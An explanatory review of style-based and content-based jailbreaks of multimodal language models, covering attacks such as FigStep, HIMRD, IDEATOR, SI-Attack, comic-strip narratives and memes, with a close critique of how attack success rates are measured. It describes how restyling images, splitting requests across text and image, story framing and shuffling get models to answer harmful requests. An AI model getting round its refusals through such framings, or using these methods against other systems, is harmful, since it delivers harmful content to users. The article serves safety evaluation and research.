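# Style-based jailbreaks of multimodal language models

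## What a style-based jailbreak is

A style-based jailbreak gets an AI model to answer a harmful request by changing how the request looks or sounds while keeping what it asks for the same. For example, a model that refuses a blunt question may answer it when it is rewritten as a poem, and a model that refuses a request containing a photograph may answer when the photograph is turned into a pencil sketch. The models involved are language models, which write text by predicting it a small piece at a time, and especially multimodal ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which also take images, and sometimes audio, as input.

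### From picture to refusal

A language model processes text as vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, so a picture must also be converted into vectors. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as three parts in sequence. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on pictures, condenses the picture into vectors that represent its contents. A connector converts those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its reply from the converted vectors and the vectors of the typed question.

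The connector can be very simple. In the first models of the LLaVA family, as *Adversarial Style Optimization* (2026) recounts, it was a single linear layer: if v is a vector from the encoder and W is a matrix learned in training, the language model gets W·v, which has the same length as the vector for a word. From there on, a patch of a picture is just one more item in the sequence, though one that matches no entry in the vocabulary. (Some multimodal models have a different shape. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey of the field, also describe single networks that handle text and images in a shared code from the start.)

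A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. A language model trained only on web text will continue almost anything, so developers add safety training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, including some where the right reply to a dangerous question is to decline. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both stages teach the model a tendency to refuse from examples, not a list of banned subjects, so it may refuse reliably on inputs that resemble the examples and less reliably on inputs that don't. This idea is known as mismatched generalisation.

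Pictures are a particular concern because, as Gong and colleagues point out, safety training has concentrated on text-only models. Builders of open multimodal models often take a language model that already refuses harmful requests, attach an encoder and a connector, and never run safety training on the combined model. Gong and colleagues also compared two versions of the multimodal model MiniGPT-4 on plain harmful questions in text, and the results suggest how much the language model matters. The version built on Llama-2-Chat, which had strict safety training, gave a prohibited answer to 23.8% of the questions. The version built on Vicuna, a language model of the same size, did so for 50.6%. These are small open models from 2023, and current commercial ones may well behave differently.

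A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues defines the attacker's problem as finding inputs x that maximise the expected harmfulness of the model's output while keeping the visible toxicity of x below a threshold. This toxicity limit suits attacks that hide their harmful content, but it fits style-based jailbreaks poorly because a harmful question in an odd tone can still be clearly recognisable as harmful.

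Style-based jailbreaks also differ from adversarial perturbations, the older kind of attack on image models. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines these by a limit on the distance between the original and the altered input, ‖x_adv − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is so small that people don't notice the change. Redrawing a photograph as a pencil sketch exceeds that limit because it visibly changes nearly every pixel. A change of style only has to preserve the input's meaning.

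### Style and content

An input's content is what it depicts or asks for, and its style is how it presents that content. Style includes medium, texture and lighting in an image, tone, register and form in a text, and manner of speaking in audio. *Adversarial Style Optimization*, the 2026 study that supplies most of the evidence on images, makes this distinction for images, but it applies to other kinds of input too. The study's central claim, stylistic inconsistency, depends on the distinction: a model understands content in any style but reliably refuses harmful content only in some styles.

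A workable test of whether two versions of a request differ in style or content is to ask a person to describe each one. If the descriptions match, the versions differ in style; otherwise, the content has changed.

A user could send a photograph of a bicycle with the typed question "How do I take the front wheel off?", or a pencil sketch of the same bicycle with the same question. A person would describe both requests as something like "they have a bicycle and want to remove the front wheel", so this is a change of style. But if the sketch shows a plain nut instead of the lever that holds the wheel in place, the correct answer is different, and a careful observer would describe a different bicycle. Image-editing software can easily make this sort of change even when the instruction is only to redraw something "as a pencil sketch", so the test has to be applied to the actual sketch.

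In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) checked whether people still judge a written answer's harmfulness the same way after its style changes. They had a language model rewrite answers from a set of 100, half of them harmful, as bullet lists, news copy and stories. Annotators who had not seen the original labels then marked the rewritten answers as harmful or harmless. Their labels agreed with the originals at a rate of 1.0 for the lists, 0.99 for the news copy and 1.0 for the stories. A harm label captures much less than a full description would, but the check shows that heavy restyling can preserve the content that matters for safety.

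Plenty of changes sit near the border, and it helps to have seen a few before meeting the experiments.

- A metaphor. "How do I put my router to sleep for the night?" and "How do I switch my router off for the night?" get the same description from nearly everyone, so this metaphor is style. A denser one, which some readers take for a question about bedtime, has made the content itself unclear, and a model that answers it may simply have missed what it was about. Requests in verse run into this constantly.
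- A changed verb. "How do I take the front wheel off?" and "How do I check the front wheel?" differ by a few letters and ask for different jobs, so the content has changed, however small the edit. "How do mechanics take a front wheel off?" is harder. Some people would hear the same request, others a question about what mechanics do.
- An added excuse. "I run a repair shop and a customer is waiting. How do I take the front wheel off?" asks for the same thing, but a description would probably mention the shop. The request has acquired a claimed fact and a reason to comply. That is framing, and it needs separate treatment from tone or form, because a model could sensibly answer differently once it has a reason.
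- Words drawn as a picture. If the question about the wheel appears as lettering inside an image, people describe the request just as before. By the test, this is style.

Published work mostly classifies that last case as content-based. *Adversarial Style Optimization* lists FigStep, Gong and colleagues' attack that puts the words of a request into an image, among the content-based attacks. This is reasonable because the attack moves harmful content out of the channel where safety training is strongest and into another, which is a bigger change than redrawing a picture. It is sensible to follow that usage and count a move between text and image as content-based, although the description test alone would not classify it that way.

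### Content-based jailbreaks

A content-based jailbreak changes what an input depicts or asks, or moves harmful content to another place or modality. In *Heuristic-Induced Multimodal Risk Distribution Jailbreak Attack for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2024) sort earlier attacks on multimodal models by where the harmful request appears. Text-centred attacks put the request in the typed prompt and pair it with an image that is either blank or perturbed to make the model more likely to answer. Image-centred attacks put the request in the image, and the typed prompt only refers to it. Ma and colleagues argue that both kinds leave the complete request in one place, where the model has a fair chance of recognising it.

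Researchers later used three attacks from this family as base attacks, meaning existing jailbreaks to which they added a change of style. The query-relevant image attack, from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), pairs a harmful question with an image of what the question is about. *IDEATOR* (2024) uses a multimodal model to invent pairs of text and image, try them on the target, and revise them based on the target's replies. HIMRD, from Ma and colleagues, splits a harmful request between text and image so that neither part expresses the harmful intent alone.

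Liu and colleagues tested the query-relevant attack on LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model. With pictures unrelated to the question, the model answered only 5.1% of requests about illegal activity and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. Related pictures raised the rates considerably. They hypothesized that a related picture activates the connector, which had no safety training, while an unrelated one leaves the response to the language model. But their larger table, which separates the parts of the attack, shows that nearly all the gain comes with the key phrase drawn as lettering. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, averaged over thirteen categories of request, the success rate was 41.0% with text alone, 45.4% with a generated picture of the subject, 71.5% with the lettering, and 72.1% with both picture and lettering. Any later study that restyles these combined images therefore also restyles written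 words, which a model must still be able to read.

HIMRD has a higher baseline success rate. Ma and colleagues report an average of 90% on seven open models and about 68% on three closed ones, so adding a change of style has less room to raise the rate on the open models.

Content-based attacks don't hold style constant either. *IDEATOR* generates images that include cartoon drawings, and it iteratively refines its images to look less harmful. When such an attack succeeds, the cartoon style may be part of the reason. The two families are therefore less separate in practice than their definitions suggest, and the cleanest evidence about style comes from experiments that change only the style of a finished attack.

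### Attack success rate

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. With N requests P₁ to P_N and the model's responses R₁ to R_N,

ASR = (1/N) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(R_N, P_N)]

where J, the judge, gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else. The judge may be a person, but it is usually another language model, since studies produce thousands of responses. (Gong and colleagues did it by hand and reviewed 66,000.)

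A score of 0 doesn't always mean the model refused. Liu and colleagues noticed that some models looked safe because they had failed to read the image or had gone off topic, so they report a separate refusal rate. A sketch too faint to make out would also lower the success rate without making the model safer. The criteria for a 1 vary too. Under MM-SafetyBench's scoring rules, a response to a political question is unsafe if it expresses a political opinion, and a response to a legal, financial or medical question is unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer and a warning of risk. Those categories contain 708 of the benchmark's 1,680 questions, about 42%, so an average over the whole set is a poor measure of how often a model gives dangerous instructions.

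Even with the criteria settled, there are three ways to misread the number.

Eiras and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge, a language model fine-tuned to label answers as harmful or harmless, with human labels. It missed 12% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Suppose a target model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A judge with those error rates would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 198 of the 900 harmless ones, so the reported rate would be 28.6% instead of 10%. If a change of style then doubled the harmful answers to 200, the judge would catch 176 of them and wrongly flag 176 of the 800 harmless ones. The reported rate would rise to 35.2%, an increase of 6.6 points when the true increase is 10.

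These error rates don't necessarily apply to other studies. The false-alarm rate comes from only 50 harmless answers, and plain refusals are presumably easy to label. *Adversarial Style Optimization* also used the HarmBench judge, and it reports a success rate of 1.0% for one attack on requests about illegal activity, which would be impossible if the judge had wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless responses in that test.

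The judge's errors also depend on style, which is more troubling for research on style-based jailbreaks. When Eiras and colleagues had the answers retold as stories, the HarmBench judge's misses rose from 12% to 36% and its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. On their balanced set of 100 answers, this lowers the number flagged as harmful from 55 to 39, although the human annotators saw no change in harm. If a request in a literary style draws an answer in a literary style, such a judge could undercount the attack's successes. Judges can also overcount them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, under conditions typical of attack studies, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. False alarms accounted for a disproportionate share of the high success rates reported for some attacks, including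 Best-of-N, which resubmits varied versions of a request until one works.

Trying a request more than once raises the measured success rate, even when the attack itself is unchanged. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A report that counts any success in five tries would therefore publish 41%, while one that counts a single try would publish 10% for the same weakness. A reader can't reliably convert one figure into the other, because the conversion depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. If half the requests have a 20% chance per try and the other half have none, the single-try rate is still 10%, but the five-try rate is 34%.

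Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate. On 100 requests to MiniGPT-4, with people judging the answers, *IDEATOR* succeeded on 45% with one attempt per request and on 94% with up to 21 (seven separate lines of attack, each with up to three rounds). Gong and colleagues counted a success if any of five attempts worked, so their 23.8% and 50.6% above also reflect repeated attempts. Testing a dozen styles and reporting the best one's result on the same requests is also a form of repeated trying.

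The judge's false alarms also add up over repeated tries. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, the reported success rate after 21 tries per request is 1 − 0.98²¹, or about 35%.

The last of the three problems is sampling error. A rate measured on N requests would differ somewhat on another N of the same kind. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. For a rate of 40%, this is roughly ±10 points on 100 requests and ±2.3 points on 1,700. If each version of the style gets its own sample of requests, a change from 40% to 43% is too small to detect with 100 requests per version and borderline with 1,700.

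Most style studies test the same requests in both versions, so the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many requests flip, meaning that they succeed in one version and fail in the other. Suppose that, out of 1,700 requests, 100 that had failed succeed in the new style and 50 that had succeeded fail. The net gain is 50 requests, or 2.9 points, with an uncertainty of about 2 × √150 ≈ 24 requests, so the gain is probably real. If 6 requests were gained and 3 lost out of 100, the gain would still be 3 points, but the uncertainty would be about 6 requests and the true effect could be zero or negative. Readers often can't calculate this uncertainty, because the two success rates alone don't show how many requests flipped.

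Larger samples reduce only sampling error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, regard the other two problems as more serious. They compare them to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix. They say success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. A claim about style therefore requires the same requests in plain and restyled form, the same number of tries for each, and a judge whose errors have been checked on answers to both.

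## Visual style: sketches, photographs and paintings

*Adversarial Style Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, took images from existing jailbreaks, redrew them in other styles, and counted how often four models then gave harmful answers. No other group appears to have published a replication.

Their claim of stylistic inconsistency depends on whether models understand the images as well as on whether they refuse. According to the conference abstract, models "can robustly understand content regardless of visual style". If a model recognises what a charcoal drawing shows and answers anyway, the fault lies in its safety training. But if it fails to refuse because it can't tell what the drawing shows, better vision would probably fix the problem. The study only measured how models answered, so evidence about comprehension has to come from elsewhere.

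### The sixteen styles

The authors chose sixteen styles in four groups, each with a hypothesis about how it might weaken refusal. The supplement lists them:

| Group | Styles | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and texture | Pencil sketch, charcoal drawing, ink wash painting, black and white photo, vintage photo | Texture interferes with recognising objects |
| Geometric distortion | Cubism, abstract, pixel art, low poly, surrealism | Broken-up shapes disrupt the model's understanding of how things are arranged |
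| Theme and atmosphere | Cyberpunk, steampunk, vaporwave | A strong mood primes the model for negative or unsafe contexts |
| Illustration | 1990s anime, manga, children's book illustration | Safety training may be looser for artistic images |

These hypotheses fit the main claim poorly. According to the first two, style weakens refusal by making pictures harder to understand, but stylistic inconsistency requires that models still understand them. Only the fourth is directly about safety training, suggesting that refusal might not extend to drawings if developers used few of them in that training. However, the first group did best in the results, and 1990s anime, from the fourth, did noticeably worse.

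Some of these styles probably change an image's content as well. A cyberpunk version of a street would have neon signs that the original didn't, and a surrealist version could contain almost anything. The authors believe their final images keep a meaning people can recognise, but they don't report checking this with human viewers.

### How the experiment worked

The targets were two open models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 questions, and VLBreakBench, the benchmark released with the IDEATOR attack. The base attacks were the query-relevant image attack, HIMRD, IDEATOR, and SI-Attack, which shuffles the words of a prompt or the patches of an image. Answers were judged using HarmBench.

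In the first stage, an ordinary image editor applied every style to every attack image, and the researchers kept the style with the highest success rate for each pair of model and attack. In the second, they trained the editor to find variants of that style that lower the refusal rate, using the target's responses and the judge's verdicts as feedback. The editor could make several attempts at each request.

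Every image in the study was therefore already part of a jailbreak. The study did not pair a plain harmful question with a plain photograph, then with a sketch of that photograph, and compare the responses, though most people would imagine that comparison on hearing that a sketch can get past a model's defences. The results show how much style adds to an attack that already works some of the time, but not whether style would affect a model that reliably refuses the plain version.

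### The measured gains

*Adversarial Style Optimization* gives success rates before and after the full two-stage method, in per cent:

| Base attack | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-relevant images (MM-SafetyBench) | 38.99 → 42.98 | 37.80 → 44.35 | 54.26 → 57.36 | 55.04 → 62.79 |
| SI-Attack (MM-SafetyBench) | 39.31 → 42.58 | 37.82 → 44.25 | 53.49 → 57.36 | 55.81 → 62.02 |
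| HIMRD (MM-SafetyBench) | 87.38 → 89.52 | 52.92 → 55.42 | 72.80 → 71.77 | 75.97 → 76.74 |
| IDEATOR (VLBreakBench) | 48.28 → 53.27 | 47.06 → 52.28 | 74.82 → 75.54 | 66.19 → 66.91 |
| SI-Attack (VLBreakBench) | 49.72 → 53.16 | 48.39 → 51.28 | 75.54 → 77.70 | 58.99 → 65.47 |

Attack success rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The changes ranged from −1.0 to +7.8 points and averaged +3.6. The effect is consistent but modest compared with the success rates of the base attacks.

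The ready-made styles of the first stage had a smaller effect. The paper reports their separate effect only for the two open models on MM-SafetyBench, where the best style added between 1.3 and 2.3 points. It says the trained editor then added much more in every case, but this isn't true of HIMRD. On Qwen3-VL, the ready-made style accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 points HIMRD gained.

The study also breaks its results down by category, and for the query-relevant attack the category rates add up to the Qwen3-VL totals. Success on illegal activity stayed at 2.1% and on malware at 29.6%. Fraud rose from 5.2% to 9.7%, legal opinions from 34.6% to 43.1%, and political lobbying from 84.3% to 90.2%. Multiplying the rates by the benchmark's category sizes gives 67 extra successes in 1,680 requests, 36 of them in the five categories on politics, law, finance, health and government decisions. An answer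 counted as harmful in those categories may be as mild as some investment advice. The extra successes on fraud are more worrying, but they account for only seven of the 67.

### Which styles did most

The supplement compares styles on Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.1-mini under two attacks. The medium and texture group did best each time. Charcoal drawing was the most effective style on Qwen3-VL with HIMRD, and black and white photo was the most effective on GPT-4.1-mini with the query-relevant attack. The authors infer that both models are weak against the same region of styles, but that each has its own weak spot within it. That may be right, though the two examples they highlight differ in the attack as well as the model.

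With HIMRD on Qwen3-VL, the texture styles outperformed the other styles, but a typical one seems to have had almost no effect compared with the original picture. The texture styles averaged "above 87%", according to the supplement, and the unaltered attack had a success rate of 87.4%. The weaker styles presumably made the attack worse.

This ranking may have little to do with safety training. Many of the attack images contain lettering or other details that the model must make out before it can answer harmfully. Lettering stays fully legible under a black and white filter but not in a Cubist style. Texture styles might rank first because they interfere least with the attack, and the study offers no way to distinguish this from a real weakness to texture.

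The best style was also chosen and scored on the same requests, which inflates its result. The inflation depends on how many requests flip, a figure that isn't published. Suppose that none of the sixteen styles had any real effect, and that each flipped 150 of the 1,680 requests at random. The net change for one style would then have a standard deviation of √150, or about 12 requests. The best of sixteen independent draws is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning style would appear to gain about 22 requests, or 1.3 points, which is the bottom of the reported range. With 50 random flips, the apparent gain would be only about 0.7 points.

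Choosing the style on half of the requests and scoring it on the other half would have removed the problem at little cost.

### More tries for the styled attack

The second stage brought larger gains, but it also gave the styled attack more attempts. In the main experiments the editor could try each request up to ten times, and the paper reports no baseline with the same number of attempts.

The supplement shows how much the attempts matter, using IDEATOR on the two open models:

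| Maximum attempts | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.28% | 47.06% |
| 5 | 52.72% | 49.94% |
| 10 | 53.27% | 52.28% |
| 15 | 53.72% | 52.83% |

The success rates in the top row match those of the unstyled attack to two decimal places. If "zero attempts" means that the editor never changed the image, this match is expected, and the study has no single-attempt result for the trained editor. But the supplement describes it as "no re-exploration", which sounds more like one pass without retries. In that case, one pass of restyling did not raise the success rate.

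Retries alone could produce a gain of this size. On Qwen3-VL, 51.7% of requests failed without styling. If each of these had a 1% chance per attempt of scoring as a success for any reason, including a lucky response or a false alarm by the judge, ten independent attempts would turn 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of them into successes. That would add 4.9 points, and the reported gain is 5.0. The style may still have contributed, but this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of retries. Ten ordinary pencil sketches per request from the untrained editor, or ten fresh responses to the original image, would be a fair baseline and easy to run.

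The judge is a further difficulty because HarmBench supplied both part of the training signal and the final score. Training could therefore reward the editor for images whose answers the judge wrongly flags as harmful, as well as for images that draw out real harm. The study notes that a second measure, the harmfulness score, usually rose along with the success rate, but this score is the same judge's confidence in its verdict, so it isn't independent confirmation. The study reports no human labels, which would have helped even for a few hundred answers.

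The stated aim of the second stage was to find as many working attacks as possible, and ten tries per request is a reasonable number for a company testing its own model. The resulting numbers are a problem only when they are used to measure how sensitive models are to style.

### Small samples behind the commercial results

The authors don't state how many requests they sent to the commercial models, but the percentages give it away. Nearly all of them match whole numbers of successes out of 129 requests for MM-SafetyBench and 139 for VLBreakBench. The following counts are arithmetic from the published rates, not figures that the authors report:

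| Base attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Query-relevant images, of 129 | 70 → 74 | 71 → 81 |
| SI-Attack, of 129 | 69 → 74 | 72 → 80 |
| HIMRD, of 129 | no match | 98 → 99 |
| IDEATOR, of 139 | 104 → 105 | 92 → 93 |
| SI-Attack, of 139 | 105 → 108 | 82 → 91 |

Success fell only for HIMRD on GPT-4.1-mini, where the rates would fit 91 successes in 125 requests and 89 in 124. Perhaps a few requests there produced no usable response.

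Five of the nine gains in the table are therefore between one and four requests. Even with no requests lost, a net gain of four involves four flips and has an uncertainty of 2 × √4, or 4 requests, so it is borderline at best. Gains of one or three requests are indistinguishable from zero.

The gains of eight, nine and ten requests on Gemini-2.5-Flash are less likely to be noise. A net gain of ten exceeds its uncertainty if no more than 24 requests changed outcome, for example 17 gained and 7 lost, which is plausible. All nine changes also go in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance alone. However, extra attempts would also push all nine upwards, so this agreement is weak evidence for an effect of style in particular.

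Sampling error matters much less for the full method on the open models, which were tested on about 1,680 requests from MM-SafetyBench. The gain of 67 requests on Qwen3-VL with the query-relevant attack would exceed its sampling error even if a thousand requests had changed outcome.

### The authors' controls

Two experiments in the supplement address some of these doubts. One repeats the comparison five times with different random seeds, for the query-relevant attack and IDEATOR on both open models. The averages with styling stay above those without, and the one-standard-deviation error bars never overlap, so chance doesn't explain the gains on these models. But each repeat compares the same many-attempt method with the same baseline, and the authors didn't repeat the experiments on commercial models, where chance is a more serious possibility.

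The other experiment tested whether any damage to the picture would also make attacks more successful, by adding random noise at five strengths to the query-relevant images. On GPT-4.1-mini, the noise lowered the attack success rate from 54.26% to between 48.03% and 50.75%, while the optimised style raised it to 57.36%. This is the paper's best evidence that style has an effect that degrading the image does not.

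None of the five noise rates matches a whole number of successes out of 129, so the noise runs probably used a different number of requests from the baseline. If the requests themselves also differed, that could explain some of the fall.

Noise did better on Qwen3-VL. Four of the five strengths raised the success rate above the baseline of 38.99%, and the best reached 40.48%, or 680 of 1,680 requests. The best of the sixteen ready-made styles also scored 40.48%, so choosing among styles gained no more than choosing among noise strengths on the only model for which the study gives both figures. The optimised style beat noise, at 42.98%, but the supplement mentions no retries for the noisy images. A fair comparison would have tried ten differently noisy copies of each image.

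In my reading, the full method clearly finds more successful attacks on open models, but how much of that is due to style is unknown.

### Whether models recognise restyled pictures

Evidence on comprehension comes from studies unrelated to jailbreaks, and it supports the paper's claim better for some styles than for others.

*GSM8K-V* (2025) presents school mathematics problems as pictures in the style of Pixar films, in the style of Studio Ghibli's animation, and in a realistic style. Style made almost no difference to accuracy, with GPT-4o solving 27.3%, 28.9% and 29.7% of the problems respectively, and the scores of two versions of Qwen2.5-VL varying by less than a point. But all three styles are clean and well lit, and the models failed most of the problems in each, so a moderate loss of comprehension could have gone unnoticed.

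Li, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SAVER*, ran a more direct test. They took photographs with at least five labelled objects, used an image generator to produce cartoon, video-game, graffiti, painting and sketch versions, and removed poor conversions by hand. Thirteen models then described the images. The measure was the share of objects in a description that weren't in the picture:

| Model | Photograph | Sketch | Painting | Graffiti | Cartoon |
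|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 6.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 14.8% | 13.2% |

All thirteen models hallucinated a larger share of objects in every style than in the photographs. The image generator may have caused some of these errors, since converting a photograph to a cartoon can add an object that the original labels don't include. The models are also older than those in the jailbreak study. Qwen-VL, for example, is an early predecessor of Qwen3-VL.

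Newer models still have some of this problem. *LaViSA* (2026) tests whether a model can use a picture to work out which meaning of an ambiguous sentence is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in that test, did better with photorealistic images than with cartoon-style ones. This task is harder than naming what a picture shows, so the model may have recognised what was in the cartoons and still chosen the wrong meaning.

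"Regardless of visual style" is therefore too strong, though it looks about right for sketches, which lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro by less than a point each. This slightly strengthens the case for stylistic inconsistency. Sketches belong to the group of styles that had the most effect in the jailbreak experiments, and a strong model apparently recognises a sketch nearly as well as a photograph, so misreading is a less likely reason for its failure to refuse. The result also fits the more mundane explanation that sketching preserves an attack that cubism would destroy.

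Testing both comprehension and refusal on the same restyled images would settle the matter. Existing benchmarks already contain the parts needed for this. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) includes style-transferred images among its tests of perception. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) shows models images containing a written instruction, harmful in some cases and benign in others, always with the same neutral request to describe the image. It then checks whether slight visual changes alter the response. Replacing those slight changes with different styles would test the effect of style on plain harmful instructions, with no other jailbreak involved, and the benign instructions would show whether the model could still read the words.

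### How far refusal depends on the picture

In many models, refusal depends little on the image, which limits how much image style can weaken it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) measured refusal in ten models while varying the typed question and the image separately. Five of the ten refused harmful questions more than 90% of the time, whether the accompanying image was harmful, blank or missing. When a harmless question came with a harmful image, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time.

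Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one exception. It refused 90.7% of harmful questions in text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before complying, so the image seems to have reframed the request.

Pictures also matter more when the typed question is neutral. With neutral questions, models refused between 10% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, when shown photographs and other natural images of harmful things, and between 61% and 100% of the time when shown harmful words drawn as lettering. Turning a photograph into a sketch can therefore lower the refusal rate very little for a model already near 10%, but could lower it much more for a model near 93%.

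Visual style may matter more for its effect on the lettering than on the picture. The query-relevant attack gets most of its strength from a key phrase drawn in the image, and models refuse such words more readily than they refuse pictures. A style that roughens the letters could make them slightly less likely to trigger refusal while leaving them readable. This is speculation, but repeating the experiment without the lettering would test it.

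### Comics and memes

Other studies report much larger effects from cartoons and memes, but they change a great deal more than style.

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) put 200 harmful requests into simple three-panel comics and asked twenty models to continue the story. They tried up to five kinds of comic for each request and counted the request as successful if any of them worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 90.0% of the requests as comics, compared with 14.5% in plain text. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 6.5% in plain text to 39.0% with comics. The extra tries account for only a minor part of the increase, since the best single kind of comic succeeded 75.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

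It would be easy to conclude that models drop their guard for cartoons. Tan and colleagues checked this by telling the same stories in text, with no pictures, to three smaller open models. Each version had the same set of story types, so the number of tries was equal:

| Model | Request without a story | Story in text | Story as a comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
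| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the text story accounts for nearly all of the comic's effect, and on Gemma 3 the text story works better than the comic. The pictures add a large effect, about 20 points, only on Llama 3.2 Vision. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the weakness to the invitation to continue a story. The extra 20 points may not come from drawing style, because the comic also moves the request from text into an image, and nobody tested photographic versions of the comics.

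The same study also tested requests whose text was laid over an unrelated meme-style image, with no story. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered these harmfully at most 5.5% of the time, less often than it did for plain text. Most of the other models also gave fewer harmful answers than for plain text, so an informal-looking picture is evidently not enough to jailbreak them.

Memes that match the request, however, lowered refusals and raised harmful responses in all fourteen open models tested in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025). Lee, Jang and colleagues collected real memes, had a language model write harmful instructions related to each one, and gave the models the instructions with and without the meme. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 74.8% of the instructions without the meme and 39.1% with it, while the refusal rate of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell only from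 90.2% to 79.5%.

These figures compare prompts with a meme to prompts with no image, so they can't show whether the meme's style played any part. A related photograph might have worked just as well, as related pictures did for the LLaVA models in the original query-relevant experiments. Some of the answers may not have been harmful either. The judge called 70.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's responses to prompts with memes harmful, but a second judge found that only 17.2% of the model's responses carried out the instruction.

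In another result relevant to comprehension, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 39.1% of the time when the meme and the harmful instruction arrived together, but 61.1% when it was first asked to describe the meme and received the instruction in the next turn. Describing the meme first restored more than half of the lost refusals. Twelve of the fourteen models refused more often with this extra step, although the difference was small for several of them.

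## Shuffled and simply transformed images

The claim of stylistic inconsistency closely resembles an earlier claim about the order of an input's parts. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) argued that multimodal models still understand a harmful request when its words and the pieces of its image are shuffled, but refuse it much less often. They built SI-Attack on this idea and reported very large gains. *Adversarial Style Optimization* tested the attack on newer models and found almost no gain.

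Shuffling is in one way a cleaner change than restyling, because it doesn't need an image generator, which might add or remove objects. But shuffling the words in a sentence can obscure its meaning. "The van hit the bus" and "The bus hit the van" contain the same words, so a reader who sees them shuffled can't tell which vehicle hit the other.

### One score for comprehension and safety

SI-Attack splits the typed text into words and the picture into four blocks, shuffles both, and sends the result to the target model. The judge, GPT-3.5, compares the reply with the original question and scores it from 1 to 5, where 5 means harmful and fully responsive. A score of 4 or more counts as a success. If the score is lower, the program shuffles again, up to ten tries, and keeps the highest-scoring version.

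Zhao and colleagues used this one score to measure both comprehension and safety, reasoning that a model can reach 5 only if it understood the request and failed to refuse it. This holds for a genuine success, but a low score is ambiguous because a model could get one either by refusing the request or by not understanding it. They cite older work on the language model BERT and on matching pictures to captions as evidence that models generally cope with shuffled input, but matching pictures to captions is easier than following an instruction.

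In a side experiment where the words were shuffled every time, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 67.0% of requests about illegal activity when the picture was whole and 80.4% when it was cut into four blocks. The rate fell to 68.0% with 16 blocks and 64.9% with 64. The researchers explain that a finely cut picture becomes hard to understand, so the four-block version presumably works because the model can still recognize what it shows.

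Their first experiments also favoured shuffling, though less obviously, by trying three random shuffles of each request and counting only the highest score. This would raise the average even if shuffling did nothing. With shuffled text, the average score on illegal activity rose from 1.65 to 3.38 for InternVL-2 and from 2.48 to 3.32 for LLaVA-NeXT, both open models.

### Results on eight models

The main experiments added shuffling to existing attacks, including the query-relevant images of MM-SafetyBench and HADES, an attack whose images are crafted to amplify a harmful request. Success rates, in per cent, were:

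| Model | MM-SafetyBench | HADES |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.0 → 62.7 | 47.2 → 82.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.2 → 62.4 | 15.3 → 86.1 |
| InternVL-2 | 40.3 → 71.0 | 8.8 → 79.9 |
| VLGuard | 9.5 → 40.8 | 4.4 → 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.8 → 68.6 | 5.3 → 60.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 → 47.2 | 0.4 → 10.3 |
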